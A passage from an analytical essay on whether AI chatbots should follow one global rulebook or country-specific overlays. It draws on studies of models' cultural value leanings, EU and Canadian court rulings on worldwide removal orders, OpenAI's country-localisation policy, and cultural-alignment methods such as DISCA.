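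But location often changes what people need. Encouragement to come out may be good advice for a gay teenager in Hamburg and dangerous advice for one in a country where homosexuality is a crime. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin distinguished equal treatment, in which everyone gets the same thing, from treatment as an equal, in which everyone's interests get the same concern. Sending both teenagers the same reply would be equal treatment, but it would not show equal concern for their interests. Social norms can matter as much as laws. Where divorce is frowned upon, a woman who leaves her husband may lose the only people who would look after her if she fell ill.

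This shows that answers should sometimes differ, but it doesn't show that the rules should. A single rule that chatbots must warn users about legal or physical danger where they live produces different replies in Hamburg and elsewhere. *Towards Cross-lingual Values Judgment* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a test for language models, covering 14 languages, that is built on this principle. On issues where no recognised standard exists, a reply in any of them passes only if it respects local laws and cultural feelings.

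A single rule can't adjust for a difference that lies only in what most of the user's neighbours think. The argument from equal treatment is strongest in this case, because a national average is a poor guide to any one person. Countries do have recognisable outlooks. Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues (2026), in *PLURAL*, trained a simple program to guess which of five countries people came from, using their answers to a survey on values. It was right 89.4% of the time, against 20% for chance, but it needed each person's answers to the whole survey. When Haslett, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Made-in China, Thinking in America*, compared about 500 Chinese and 500 American participants on 36 moral statements, the average Chinese answers were slightly closer to those of individual Americans than to those of individual Chinese. A chatbot that gave every Chinese user the typical Chinese view would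 misjudge many of them.

A single written rule doesn't guarantee equal treatment either. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Claude's values across models and languages* reported on 309,815 conversations in 20 languages. An AI tool labelled which of 339 values each of Claude's replies expressed, and the researchers adjusted for the task, the topic and the values users expressed. Claude's replies were warmest in Hindi and Arabic, where it affirmed people's ideas more, and most rigorous in English and Russian, where it challenged their assumptions more. Two people who ask about the same business plan, one in Hindi and one in Russian, could therefore come away with different impressions of how good it is.

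Anthropic doesn't yet know what causes this or how much of it is desirable. Some of it may be ordinary politeness, which differs between languages. But an entrepreneur writing in Hindi has as much money at stake as one writing in Russian, and because nobody chose the difference, nobody can give the reason that the first premise requires. The argument is more convincing against accidental differences like this one than against a country overlay that a panel has discussed and approved. It also doesn't help a company choose the rule, because refusing everyone would also treat them equally.

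### Harm that crosses borders

The second argument concerns people who may never use the chatbot:

1. A country's panel can settle by itself only matters that mainly affect people in that country.
2. Some chatbot replies help users to harm people in other countries.
3. So no country should settle alone how chatbots handle requests for such help.

This shows only that other countries should have a say. The case for a common rule also depends on the fact that an attacker needs only one lenient version. If chatbots in 189 countries refused to help people break into hospital computers and chatbots in one country agreed, attackers everywhere would pretend to be in that country, and the refusals elsewhere would not protect hospitals.

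The argument covers help with cyberattacks, weapons and fraud. It also covers some content about foreigners, such as fake sexual images of a singer who lives abroad or invented accusations against another country's politician. It doesn't cover a chatbot's tone, whether it acts as a companion or how human it seems, because people in other countries who dislike these traits aren't harmed when someone else's chatbot has them.

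But people can share nearly anything a chatbot writes across borders. A joke requested in Copenhagen can reach Jakarta within minutes and upset people there. If any effect abroad justified a common rule, nearly every behaviour would need one, and the country that took offence most easily would have grounds to restrict what everyone's chatbot says.

Courts have dealt with a similar problem over search engines and social networks. People in the European Union can ask a search engine to remove certain links from searches for their name. The French data protection authority, CNIL, wanted Google to remove such links worldwide and fined the company in 2016 for not doing so. The Court of Justice of the European Union, the EU's highest court, largely sided with Google that September three years later. Under its *Judgment in Case C-507/17* (2019), Google must remove the links from its versions for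 all the member states and discourage people there from reaching them through other versions, but EU law doesn't require it to remove them everywhere. The court accepted that worldwide removal would protect people more fully, according to the London barristers' chambers 5RB. But many other countries don't recognise this right, and the balance between privacy and access to information is likely to vary greatly around the world.

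Nine days later the court left more room for worldwide orders, in a case that the Austrian Green politician Eva Glawischnig-Piesczek had brought over a Facebook comment that Austrian courts considered defamatory. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment in Case C-18/18 Eva Glawischnig-Piesczek v Facebook Ireland Limited* (2019) allows national courts to order the worldwide removal of such a comment, along with identical and some equivalent ones, as long as the orders respect international law. Facebook and digital rights activists attacked the ruling, and the European Audiovisual Observatory notes that they objected especially to the vagueness of "equivalent".

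The two judgments are more alike than they look, because the court neither required nor forbade worldwide removal in either case. IPPT's *Google v CNIL* (2019) points out that even for search results, national authorities may still order worldwide removal where they find it appropriate. The cases were also decided under different legislation, so they don't establish a general test. Still, they suggest an answer to the problem of the travelling joke. Almost every country lets people sue for defamation, but many have no right to the removal of lawful links. A claim to protection abroad is strongest when the people who would have to follow the rule already regard the same thing as a harm. People in nearly every country regard breaking into hospital computers as a harm, but views on mocking a religion vary more.

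When countries disagree about what is harmful, their orders conflict. In 2017 the Supreme Court of Canada upheld, by seven votes to two, an order that Google remove a company's websites from its search results worldwide (Pitel 2017, *Worldwide Removal Order Upheld Against Google*). Within months an American judge partly blocked the order, citing American law and a threat to free speech (Roberts 2017, *Google Wins Ruling to Block Global Censorship Order from Canadian Court*). Lawfare's *No, The Canadian Supreme Court Did Not Ruin the Internet* defends the order as limited, because Google could return to the Canadian courts and show that obeying would break another country's law. Michael Geist, a Canadian law professor, is less comfortable with such orders and expects them to multiply until companies either remove content that is lawful in some countries or choose which orders to obey.

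In September 2025 a tribunal in British Columbia fined the social network X $100,000 for blocking an intimate image only in Canada. X has asked the province's Supreme Court to quash the penalty (Lethbridge Herald, 2025), arguing that hostile governments could use the same power against things Canadians say. That fear is reasonable for political speech, but it is a weaker defence of leaving the image up outside Canada, since the person in it suffers wherever it is viewed.

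A court needs a reason to apply a ruling outside its own territory, but an AI company's global default already applies everywhere, so the company needs a reason to exempt a country. Any caution like the one the EU court showed about search results therefore has to come from the company itself. If harm abroad means that Brazil can't settle a rule alone, Germany can't either, so this argument supports a common rule only if more than one country has helped to set it.

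### Accountability

A company with one public rule is easier to hold to account than a company with 200. People can hold a company to a rule only if they know what the rule is and can check whether the chatbot follows it, and each additional rule takes more work to publish, check and dispute.

One global rule is easier for outsiders to scrutinise than many national ones. For *Does Claude's Constitution Have a Culture?*, Pourdavood (2026) asked Claude 55 survey questions five times each, collecting 275 responses. One independent researcher could do this because Claude has one global default. The same test on overlays for 190 countries would take 52,250 responses. AI agents could now run and even grade most of these tests cheaply, so their number matters less than it used to. Public attention is harder to increase, because few of the journalists and campaigners who will watch a rule that affects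 a billion people will also watch the overlay for Malta.

A single rule also spreads any mistake to every country. If any given rule has a 10% chance of being badly wrong, then one worldwide rule has a 10% chance of being bad for everyone. If 190 countries set their rules independently, about 19 will get a bad one, but there is practically no chance that all of them will. The expected share of countries with a bad rule is the same either way, so this is an objection only if one worldwide mistake is worse than many scattered ones. It probably is, because people find a mistake harder to notice when no other country does things differently. A single rule also concentrates power, because anyone (including a government) who wants to change what chatbots tell the world has only one document to influence.

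Defenders of a single rule can reply that each company has its own, so competitors provide a comparison. That comparison offers little reassurance because their models don't differ much. In *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) scored advice from three leading models on how far it put the individual before the group. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 exceeded what local opinion would predict by 0.89 and 0.92 points on a five-point scale, and Gemini 2.5 Flash exceeded it by about half as much. A company could do more to catch its own mistakes by trying an alternative rule in a few countries and publishing the results.

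The argument also depends on the single rule being specific enough to test, but wide agreement tends to make rules vague. The Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) describes this tension in the UN's Global Dialogue, whose inclusiveness gives it legitimacy but also makes it hard to agree on more than the minimum everyone accepts. A rule that chatbots should "respect all cultures" might win support in every country, but nobody could show that a company had broken it.

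### Whose values models express now

Critics of a uniform rule say it exports one culture's values to everyone else. Current models are an example of a uniform product that no international panel has shaped.

Jeripity Venkata gave the three models ten personal dilemmas, about subjects such as arranged marriage and duty to parents, on behalf of users in ten countries. Two other AI models scored the 840 replies from 1 (the group comes first) to 5 (the individual comes first). Jeripity Venkata then compared the scores with each country's answers to related questions in the World Values Survey. On average, the advice was 0.76 points more individualist than local opinion. The gap was 1.85 points for Nigeria and 0.82 for India. Among the subjects, the gap was widest for women's careers after marriage, but the models were slightly more deferential than the survey answers about challenging a manager.

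For Japan the gap was 0.43 points in the opposite direction, which Jeripity Venkata attributes to old stereotypes of Japan in the training data. A simpler possible explanation is that the models gave everyone roughly the same moderately individualist advice, which would score above Nigerian opinion and below Japanese opinion without any stereotype. The gap for Germany was 0.68 points, not much smaller than for India, so the models weren't simply passing on German values.

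Pourdavood compared Claude Sonnet 4's survey answers with those of 90 countries, using questions on which countries disagree most. Claude's answers correlated most strongly with those of Germany (0.86), the Netherlands and New Zealand, and most weakly with those of Libya (0.28). The United States came 14th. On 31 of the 47 questions with enough data, Claude's answer fell outside the range of national averages. Pourdavood concludes that Claude holds positions no human population holds.

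Claude gives one answer, while a country's figure averages the answers of many people, so it is less surprising that Claude falls outside the range of national averages. Asked how justifiable homosexuality is, Claude chose 10 out of 10, and the highest national average was 9.02. An average reaches 10 only if everybody chooses 10, so any individual who chose it would also fall outside the range. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) compares models with groups of people rather than with national averages. It sorts survey respondents into five types, and current models most resemble the rarest, which accounts for 10.5% of respondents, so a minority of people have a similar outlook.

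Telling Claude where the user lives made little difference in Pourdavood's study. The researcher rewrote the questions as requests for advice and named one of 12 countries in each. The position implied by the advice stayed the same in three-quarters of the comparisons. Jeripity Venkata, however, found that naming a country made all three models' advice less individualist. The studies used different versions of Claude and different questions, so it's unclear how far models adapt. Changing the language isn't a reliable way to adapt the advice, since Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli (2026) found that one model's moral judgments varied between languages but didn't match the differences between countries.

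It doesn't help much either if the developer comes from another country. Haslett and colleagues gave ten Chinese and ten American models two surveys on moral questions, and all 20 answered more like Americans than like Chinese people. On the World Values Survey questions, the Chinese models' lean towards American answers was only about a tenth weaker than the American models'.

Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, urge caution about such measurements. For each of 12 models and ten survey questions, they calculated

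$$\text{NSR}=\frac{\sigma_{\text{seed}}+\sigma_{\text{prompt}}}{\sigma_{\text{culture}}}$$

Researchers added up how much a model's answer varies when they repeat the question and when they reword the instructions, then divided the total by how much the models' average answers differ from one another. The ratio exceeded 1 in 49 of 117 cases, so in those cases noise was larger than the differences between models. Changing the instructions from neutral to friendly or combative moved one model by 2.4 units on a standard map of cultural values, about as far as some countries are from each other.

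This is a good reason to distrust rankings of individual models, or a claim that Claude is more German than American, but a much weaker reason to doubt the lean that models share. The ratio's denominator measures differences between models, so if they all lean the same way, the denominator will be small and the ratio high. Every model that Nguyen and Ahmad could place on the map, including the Chinese ones, fell in the half that stresses self-expression.

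So the charge has a factual basis, but a gap between a chatbot's advice and local opinion isn't automatically a fault. The Nigerian average includes the views of husbands as well as the wives who ask whether to keep their jobs. A chatbot that matched the average exactly would more often tell a woman to give up work because her neighbours think she should. She can fairly demand advice that takes account of what might happen to her if she follows it, and a uniform rule can require that.

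### Whether more countries answer the charge

A company might respond by basing its rule on a verdict from many countries. On some questions, this answers the objection. For example, large majorities on all four of Meta's 2023 panels accepted the use of past conversations if the user knew about it and could delete them. A rule that reflects such results isn't merely an American preference, and the charge that it is becomes weaker with each further country that agrees.

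On questions where opinion is divided, a multi-country verdict mostly enlarges the group that imposes its choice on others. If the four countries' combined results kept personalisation off, they would still overrule most Brazilians. Those Brazilians would have a weaker complaint than if they had never been asked, because they took part and lost, but this matters only if they had reason to accept the vote. Adding countries gives more people a share in the verdict, but it also makes each country already included less likely to get the rule it wants.

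The number of countries can also make an exercise look more representative than it is. Agarwal and colleagues note that PRISM, a collection of people's preferences between chatbot replies, covers 75 countries but drew over 40% of its participants from the United States and Britain. Meta's forums on AI recruited more evenly across countries, but covered far fewer of them.

Even a perfectly composed panel might change less than people expect. Pourdavood suspects that Claude's constitution reinforces the lean in the model's training data and wants people from around the world to write such documents. But the Chinese models lean the same way without Anthropic's constitution, which suggests that much of the lean comes from training data or from methods that developers share. A panel could approve a rule on family advice and the model could still advise Nigerians much as before. A company that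 claims international backing for a rule should therefore test the model's replies in the countries concerned before and after adopting it.

### Which decisions the arguments reach

The strongest argument for a single rule is that some harms cross borders, but it covers only a few behaviours, mainly help with attacks, weapons and fraud, and abusive or false content about real people. The argument from equal treatment applies more widely, to accuracy, candour and the effort a chatbot puts into helping. It requires that an entrepreneur who writes in Hindi get as frank an assessment as one who writes in Russian, but it allows different advice where users face different dangers. The argument from accountability applies to every behaviour, but it is weak. It supports publishing all the rules and having few of them, but convenience for auditors can't on its own justify overriding a clear national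 verdict. Together, the three arguments give a company little reason to overrule an informed public on a chatbot's tone, on companionship or on what the chatbot does with a user's own data.

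## Country-specific rules: how they work and whom they represent

Country-specific rules seem the obvious alternative if a company has little reason to overrule an informed public on a chatbot's tone or on what it does with a user's data, but companies use "localisation" to mean several different things, some of which don't involve the public at all.

### Four things called localisation

Suppose someone in India asks a chatbot which wine to serve at a dinner. Goa has a lively alcohol trade, but selling or drinking alcohol is a crime in the state of Bihar. A company could adapt the answer on four grounds.

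A company could obey local law. A legislature can bind companies that operate in its territory whether or not they or their users agree, so a chatbot might have to stop helping people buy wine in Bihar, where alcohol is banned. The law's authority comes from the state and is only as legitimate as the state is. Avoiding a fine may not justify obeying an unjust law.

A country-specific rule could follow a local panel's verdict. For example, an Indian panel might conclude that chatbots should answer questions about alcohol and mention the health risks. Any authority the verdict has comes from how closely the panel resembles the population and how good its discussion was.

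A country-specific rule could match measured local norms. Most Indians don't drink, so a chatbot there might suggest something non-alcoholic first. But people who tell a survey researcher whether they drink are describing themselves, not voting on what a chatbot should tell a stranger. The survey therefore has no authority over a user who asks about wine, and its only use is to improve the chatbot's guess about what she wants.

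Finally, it could let her choose. She doesn't need a panel or survey to confirm her authority over her own dinner, though that authority weakens once her choice affects other people.

These grounds can conflict. The law in Bihar forbids what the user may want, and a panel could reject what a survey shows to be normal. A company that doesn't distinguish between them can also present one as having the authority of another. OpenAI lists local languages and accents, local laws, and cultural norms and values together as things that make AI locally relevant. A published law is easy to identify, but somebody has to say what a country's values are, and it matters a great deal whether a panel, a pollster or a ministry does so.

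### What panels said about tailoring

Panels have considered tailoring to culture or region at least three times, and favoured it each time. In October 2024, participants in India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey were "more supportive of culturally/regionally-tailored AI agents compared to standardized AI agents", according to Meta's *Our 2024 Community Forum on Generative AI*. American and Indian participants also preferred tailored agents in November 2025. In the forum on wearables that month, participants preferred devices tailored to cultural and regional contexts over standardised global designs, according to the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab.

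Meta and Stanford announced these findings without giving percentages or explaining what "tailored" meant. Both a 51% to 49% preference and a 90% to 10% preference would fit the announcements. The missing definition is the more serious problem, because a Turkish participant might have wanted an agent that knows when Ramadan ends, one that understands regional accents, or one that avoids criticising Atatürk. A company could badly misread a request for the right holiday calendar as a request to withhold criticism of Atatürk.

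If the proposals used the same words as the announcements, the wording also favoured one side, because "tailored" sounds better than "standardised" to most people. A general habit of agreeing with survey statements is less of a concern here than it was for the question of who should make the rules for AI glasses, because it would raise support for both types of agent and so doesn't easily explain why people preferred one type.

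Even read generously, these results don't support country overlays. Cultures and regions aren't countries, and a Zulu speaker in Durban who wants a culturally tailored agent isn't necessarily asking for a South African one. An overlay that makes agents use the same manners with everyone whose phone is in Turkey also makes the sort of assumption that, according to the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab, participants in the 2025 agents forum wanted agents to avoid. The participants' answers fit better with letting users choose, although they don't rule out a national default that users can change.

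### What OpenAI offers governments

In February 2026, OpenAI published the rules under which it will adapt ChatGPT for particular countries. The offer, part of its OpenAI for Countries programme, is aimed at governments that can't develop a leading model themselves. They help shape an adapted version of OpenAI's model, and their citizens keep access to a system as capable as the one everybody else uses. According to OpenAI, governments ask for "sovereign AI they can build with us". The pilot for Estonian students changes both the curriculum and teaching methods, and OpenAI is exploring pilots with other countries.

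Under the policy, if a legal requirement makes ChatGPT leave something out, it must tell the user in each affected reply what type of information is missing and why, without revealing the information itself. ChatGPT must also identify anything that localisation adds. These disclosures are useful because a user in a country that bans discussion of a massacre, for example, would learn that the law had removed something from the answer and could look elsewhere.

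That rule covers omissions that a law requires, but it is less clear what happens when ChatGPT leaves something out to suit local norms. OpenAI doesn't let localisation change the substance or balance of facts, which should rule out the worst cases. But a chatbot that stops suggesting wine with dinner, or stops mentioning divorce as an option to an unhappy wife, may not have changed any facts. The user would get different advice without being told that her location was the reason. The case for telling her is at least as strong as for legal omissions, because a law is public and she could have looked it up.

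OpenAI also describes no role for a panel in deciding how a country's version should differ. It develops the localised versions with governments and institutions. A government can fairly speak for its country's laws, but it is a much less reliable source on the country's culture, particularly where it punishes dissent. A ministry that can't get a restriction through parliament might find it easier to ask OpenAI for one as a matter of national values. OpenAI could guard against this by asking for a published law or a public panel's verdict before making any change beyond language and curriculum.

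### Finding the user's country and choosing the rule

To apply an overlay, the company has to determine which country a user belongs to. It can use the user's IP address, phone location, payment card or language, or the country where the user opened the account. These indicate the same country for most people, but not for an Indian nurse who works in Dubai, writes in Malayalam and pays with a card from a bank in Kerala.

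The right signal depends on the reason for the overlay. If the reason is the law, her physical location matters, because Emirati courts have power over what happens in the Emirates. If the aim is to match the norms she grew up with, the language and the card are better guides. The right signal is less clear for a panel's verdict. She lives in the Emirates and would feel the effects of a verdict there, but organisers who recruited only citizens would never have invited her, and organisers in India would probably not have found her. A company that uses one signal for every purpose will therefore apply some rules to the wrong people. Users who know how can also easily escape an overlay by hiding their location with a virtual private network.

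The next step is to turn a law, a verdict or a survey into a rule that a chatbot can follow. Some panel verdicts are nearly rules already. For example, "Keep personalisation from online activity off until the user turns it on" describes a software setting that an engineer can test. Others need much more interpretation. Most participants in all four countries of the 2023 forum wanted chatbots to be predictable and inoffensive by default, but what gives offence differs between Brazil and Germany, so someone at the company has to specify it for each country. Each detail that person adds makes the rule less a reflection of what the panel decided.

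### Getting a model to follow it

A rule about the software needs no change to the model. For a rule about what the chatbot says, the company can add instructions, adjust the model's choices as it produces an answer (called steering), or train a separate version.

Instructions are by far the cheapest, but their effect depends heavily on what they contain. Dao-Sy, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *Training-Free Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models via Persona Disagreement*, compared ways of bringing a model's moral choices closer to those of people in 20 countries. They used dilemmas in which a self-driving car must hit one of two groups, which differ in one respect, such as age or number. There are six such respects. For each, the researchers calculated how often the model spared one side, and compared the result with the choices that people in that country had made in the Moral Machine,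 an online experiment that collected 40 million decisions. They summarised the differences as a distance:

$$\text{MIS}(c)=\sqrt{\sum_{d=1}^{6}\left(m_d-h_d\right)^2}$$

Here $m_d$ is the model's rate for one respect, and $h_d$ is the rate for people in country *c*. A lower score is better. The table gives the average over the 20 countries for Phi-4, a model with 14 billion parameters.

| Method | Distance from people's choices |
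|---|---|
| No adaptation | 0.454 |
| A paragraph describing the country's values | 0.452 |
| Steering the model's internal activity | 0.430 |
| Instructions to answer as six different people from the country | 0.364 |
| The researchers' own method | 0.346 |

A distance of 0.454 means that the model was typically about 19 percentage points away from people's answers on each of the six. The paragraph about national values did not change that gap, but instructions to answer as six different people reduced it to about 15 points, and the best method to about 14.

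That method, called DISCA, treats a country as a small panel. The researchers use World Values Survey results to write four descriptions in the local language: one each for a young, a middle-aged and an older person, and one for the country as a whole. The model considers the dilemma once under each description and once without any. Software records how strongly the model leans towards one answer each time, and moves the final decision most of the way towards the average of the four leanings produced with descriptions. It then blends in the average of its earlier decisions for the same country to steady the result.

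Another of the researchers' tests casts doubt on whether the improvement shows that the model has learned something about each country. When Dao-Sy and colleagues gave the software the wrong country's descriptions, the results were barely worse. On a model with seven billion parameters, DISCA had reduced the distance by about 0.09, and using the wrong descriptions undid no more than 0.003 of that reduction. On a 14-billion-parameter model, it undid about 0.02 of roughly 0.07. Almost any country's profile would therefore have produced most of the improvement. One likely reason, which the researchers acknowledge, is that making decisions less extreme tends to reduce the distance. A model that nearly always spares the young will move closer to people almost everywhere if something makes it less certain.

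Companies could use this test before claiming that a Brazilian overlay suits Brazilians. They could show Brazilians replies from the Brazilian version and from another, such as the Turkish one, without telling them which is which. If they like both equally, the Brazilian overlay may have improved the chatbot, but it doesn't suit Brazilians any better than the Turkish one does.

A short description of a country might work better in other settings. Phi-4 is small by current standards, and choosing between two groups of pedestrians is very different from giving advice about a marriage. Jeripity Venkata found that naming the user's country shifted the advice of three leading models. The paragraph that failed also described a country's values in general terms. When Dao-Sy and colleagues tested models on everyday social norms and stated the relevant rule in the prompt, an unadapted model did better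 than one running DISCA. This suggests that a specific rule ("don't use someone's first name unless invited") is more useful to a model than a general description of a country.

Describing a culture to a model may also fail to satisfy people from that culture. In *AI as a deliberative partner fosters intercultural empathy for Americans* (2025), Latin American participants found a model's answers culturally inauthentic even though the researchers had explicitly prompted it with their culture in mind.

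Separate training costs more and doesn't guarantee a better result. *Fluent but Foreign* (2025) compares global models with several built for Indian languages and culture. The Indian models fitted Indian norms no better than the global ones did, and an American survey respondent's answers were closer to Indian values than any Indian model's were. The Indian models could write in Indian languages but did not reflect the outlook of the people who speak them. A government that pays for a national model could easily mistake fluency for cultural fit, because users notice fluency first.

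### How far a divided country should move a model

The principle behind DISCA is useful even though the software made little of it. Dao-Sy and colleagues argue that the more the members of a country's panel disagree, the less a model should move towards their average. In their simplified account, the best fraction of the full correction is

$$\gamma^*=\frac{\Delta^2}{\Delta^2+\tau^2/N}$$

where Δ is the true distance between the country and the model's default, τ² is the variance among the panel's members and *N* is their number. With four members and Δ equal to 1, a variance of 1 gives a fraction of 0.8, while a variance of 4 gives 0.5. In practice, nobody knows Δ in advance. The researchers built a more complicated refinement to approximate the idea, and the average results were slightly better without it.

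For an actual panel of several hundred people, *N* is so large that the formula would give nearly the full correction, however divided they were. It treats disagreement as noise around one true national view, which becomes easier to find as the panel grows. But the Germans who approved of personalisation disagreed with those who opposed it because they wanted something different, not because they were mistaken about what Germans think. A better reason for caution about close verdicts is that an overlay based on 52% support overrules nearly as many people as it satisfies, so the company gains little by departing from its global default.

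### Testing the result where people live

Local testing has to check whether a chatbot is useful in the country at all, because a model that follows a panel's rule about tone can still get facts about daily life there wrong. The Collective Intelligence Project worked with Factum and grassroots civil society organisations in Sri Lanka to test chatbots on practical questions before the country's 2025 local elections. Most models gave generic, irrelevant answers, often even when the question included local context. A Sri Lankan panel's rules on how chatbots should discuss elections would not have helped voters whose chatbot lacked information about how the local elections worked.

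The project's work in India is much larger. Samiksha, which it runs with Microsoft Research and Karya, an Indian organisation that pays people for small digital tasks, covers health, farming, education and law. Karya's workers across the country write the questions and judge the answers for accuracy, safety, usefulness, clarity and local relevance. By the end of 2025, Samiksha had more than 25,000 questions in 11 languages and over 100,000 human judgments. India's population and AI market make testing on this scale feasible. Nobody is likely to pay for the equivalent in Bhutan, so small countries would either go without overlays or get overlays that nobody had properly checked.

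Samiksha also measures the quality of answers, rather than whether a chatbot follows a verdict. Its judges can say whether advice about a crop disease is correct and useful in Telugu, but they aren't a panel, and nobody has asked them what chatbots ought to do. To test an overlay, a company would need to check that the chatbot follows the panel's rule in the intended country, that the rule doesn't affect answers in other countries, and that answers on unrelated subjects stay as good as before. The last check is easy to forget, but a rule that makes a chatbot more polite could also make it less willing to tell a farmer that a plan won't work.

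Users report problems that such tests might catch. In a survey by Cohere (2026), 63% of participants said that a model had violated their cultural norms at least once. Cohere sells AI systems to businesses and has an interest in the subject, and "at least once" is a low bar for people who use chatbots every day. The individual complaints are more informative. One person asked in the Kajkavian dialect of Croatian whether the number 11 tram was running and could not get an answer, although questions in English about a Toronto subway line worked even when they used the line's nicknames. Testing an overlay for Croatia only in standard Croatian would have missed this problem.

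### Whether a country is the right unit

Measuring how much people within one country differ is harder than it sounds. The largest recent attempt that concerns AI is by Wightman, Bied and De Bie (2026), in *People Are Not Just Their Countries*. They used the answers of 50,116 people in 29 European countries and Israel to the European Social Survey, on subjects such as trust, climate change, gay rights and income inequality. They put the same questions to ten models 20 times each and took each model's most common answer. For each person, model and question, they then calculated

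$$A=1-\frac{|a_{\text{person}}-a_{\text{model}}|}{R}$$

where *R* is the number of possible answers. Averaging over the questions gives a score for how closely a model matches a person.

Country made a substantial difference. Swedes were the closest to the models on average and Bulgarians the furthest, with a gap of 0.09. That was larger than the gap between any two religious groups (0.051 at most), or between people who live comfortably on their income and people who find it very difficult (0.039). Sweden and Bulgaria differ in education, wealth and religion, but such differences seem to explain little of the variation between countries. When Wightman and colleagues reweighted the samples to give every country roughly the same mix on 15 such characteristics, the differences between countries hardly shrank.

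Country was, however, a weak predictor of an individual's scores. On its own, it explained between 7.3% and 27.8% of the variation in people's scores, depending on the model. If a predictor explains a share $R^2$ of the variation, the typical error is multiplied by $\sqrt{1-R^2}$. Knowing where someone lives would therefore reduce the typical error in a guess about that person by only about 15% for the model where country mattered most, and about 4% for the model where it mattered least. Adding the 15 characteristics raised the explained share to between 27.8% and 42.8%, leaving more than half of the variation unexplained.

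These figures measure how far people's answers are from a model's, rather than from one another's. If a model answers 5 on a scale from 0 to 10, someone who answers 2 and someone who answers 8 get the same score, although they disagree sharply. The study may therefore hide differences within and between countries. The models also answered only in English.

How much country explains also depends on the subject. On 21 questions about abstract personal values, such as how much someone cares about tradition or adventure, country explained much less for six of the ten models. Wightman and colleagues suggest that broader questions may reflect a country's political climate and media. If so, an overlay has a better basis for public subjects, such as how to discuss a national controversy, than for private ones, such as how to comfort someone after a bereavement. Social scientists have argued for years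 about whether nations shape values more than class, religion or age does, and Wightman and colleagues find some support for both sides.

*Common to Whom?* (2026) criticises tests of cultural knowledge for treating whole countries as uniform, using India as its example. Panels can also fail to reflect the differences within a country. In the 2024 forum, the Nigerian and South African participants deliberated in English, and fewer than one in ten South Africans speak mainly English at home. Many of the others speak it well, but an English-language panel excludes those who don't, who are more likely to be poor and rural. An overlay for South Africa based on that panel would represent only English-speaking South Africans.

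A minority can do worse under an overlay than under a global default. A group that makes up 5% of a country would have about 12 members on a panel of 250, and the rest could outvote them on everything. Under a global default, the group might have allies abroad. Kurds who want to use Kurdish place names have a better chance with a global rule than with one that only a panel in Turkey has approved. Dao-Sy and colleagues found a similar problem on a small scale with their artificial panels. In just over half of the dilemmas, the software recorded a loss for at least one of the four imaginary citizens, even though the researchers had designed it to avoid such losses.

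Migration makes the idea of a national norm even stranger. Close to nine in ten residents of the United Arab Emirates are foreigners, many from India, Pakistan, Bangladesh and the Philippines. A version of ChatGPT that follows Emirati values would therefore reflect the values of a small minority of its users there. That may be right for questions about the law, which applies to everyone in the country, but it's much harder to justify when a Filipino nanny in Dubai asks how to deal with her mother in Manila.

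Switching rules by country would be awkward for travellers and people who live near borders. If personalisation from online activity were on by default in Brazil and off in Germany, a Brazilian who flew to Berlin for a week might find that her assistant had stopped using her online activity. If the company instead used the country of the account, a Brazilian who moved to Berlin for good could keep the Brazilian setting for decades. Some people commute by tram between Strasbourg in France and Kehl in Germany, and their phones may pick up the other country's network even at home.

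These points don't count equally against every kind of localisation. A law binds people who disagree with it, so disagreement among Indians is no objection to obeying Indian law. A panel discusses and votes because its population disagrees, though it has to include the people it claims to represent. Matching measured norms is the hardest to defend, because its only justification is that a chatbot can learn something useful about users from their country, and it can usually learn rather little. Dao-Sy and colleagues, whose method works by describing countries, say that a system should never infer a person's values from nationality and should prefer the user's stated preferences where it has them. They also point out that closeness to a population's reported views doesn't show that the majority's preference should govern a decision.

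### Letting users choose

The simplest response is to ask users for their preferences instead of guessing them. A user could tell the chatbot that she doesn't drink, likes blunt criticism and wants advice that takes her parents' wishes seriously, and it would follow these preferences whether she was in Patna, Dubai or Berlin. This would serve the Kurdish speaker, the migrant and the commuter better than any national rule.

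Panels support user settings, which reduce the need for national rules. Tsoi's *Comparing African Voices on AI* found that, after deliberating in 2024, 82.8% of Nigerian participants and 58.1% of South African participants favoured AI agents remembering people's past behaviour by default. Settings that let users choose what an agent remembers, and change that choice later, had high support in both countries, reaching 90.9% in Nigeria. Serban's *Deliberating AI in India* found that support for these settings rose by 17.9% among Indian participants, more than for any other proposal. Serban also found that opinions in India differed by age. Unlike an Indian overlay, user settings can accommodate those differences.

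But choosing takes effort, and most people leave most settings alone, so the default decides for them. Asking everyone at the start doesn't fully solve this, because people can't say how they want a chatbot to discuss a bereavement or a divorce before they have been through one. Asking about norms in every conversation would soon become tiresome, so the company still has to decide which questions are worth an interruption and what happens when the user ignores them.

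Storing stated preferences can also endanger users. A user who tells a chatbot that she has left her religion gets better advice, but the company then holds a record of it. Police could demand that record in countries where leaving a religion is a crime, and a husband could read it by picking up her phone. Some users are safest if they never have to state a preference, so the default has to be tolerable for them.

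Several decisions lie outside any one user's authority. She can't exempt herself from local law or decide for people whom the chatbot's reply might hurt, such as a neighbour she wants to humiliate or a bystander in front of her camera. She can't choose the facts either. She may ask for gentle language about vaccines, but a setting that made the chatbot agree with her about whether they work would defeat the purpose of asking.

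People also share chatbots. A class of 30 pupils may use one version, and their parents will disagree about religion and sex. Each pupil could have private settings when working alone, but the class needs a common rule when the teacher asks the chatbot a question in front of everyone. The pupils cannot simply set that rule themselves, because most countries give parents and schools some say over what children learn. Countries already run their schools differently, so a national or regional panel is a reasonable body to help set it. Families who share a tablet and friends who add an assistant to their group chat have the same problem on a smaller scale.

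Much of what companies now call localisation could be left to users, as long as they can find the settings and change them safely. A local panel would be most useful for advising on the defaults for people who never open the settings, and on chatbots in places such as schools and public offices. An Indian panel could usefully discuss what a school's chatbot should tell 14-year-olds about alcohol. It has much less reason to decide whether an adult in Goa gets a wine recommendation. Bihar's alcohol ban would apply there regardless of the panel's views.

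## A shared minimum with local variation, and where to draw the line

The remaining option is a shared minimum with local variation above it. A company's chatbot might refuse in every country to help police find members of a banned church, but have different personalisation defaults in Brazil and Germany. A panel or ministry could ask for a country overlay that changes these defaults, but not one that changes the rule about the church.

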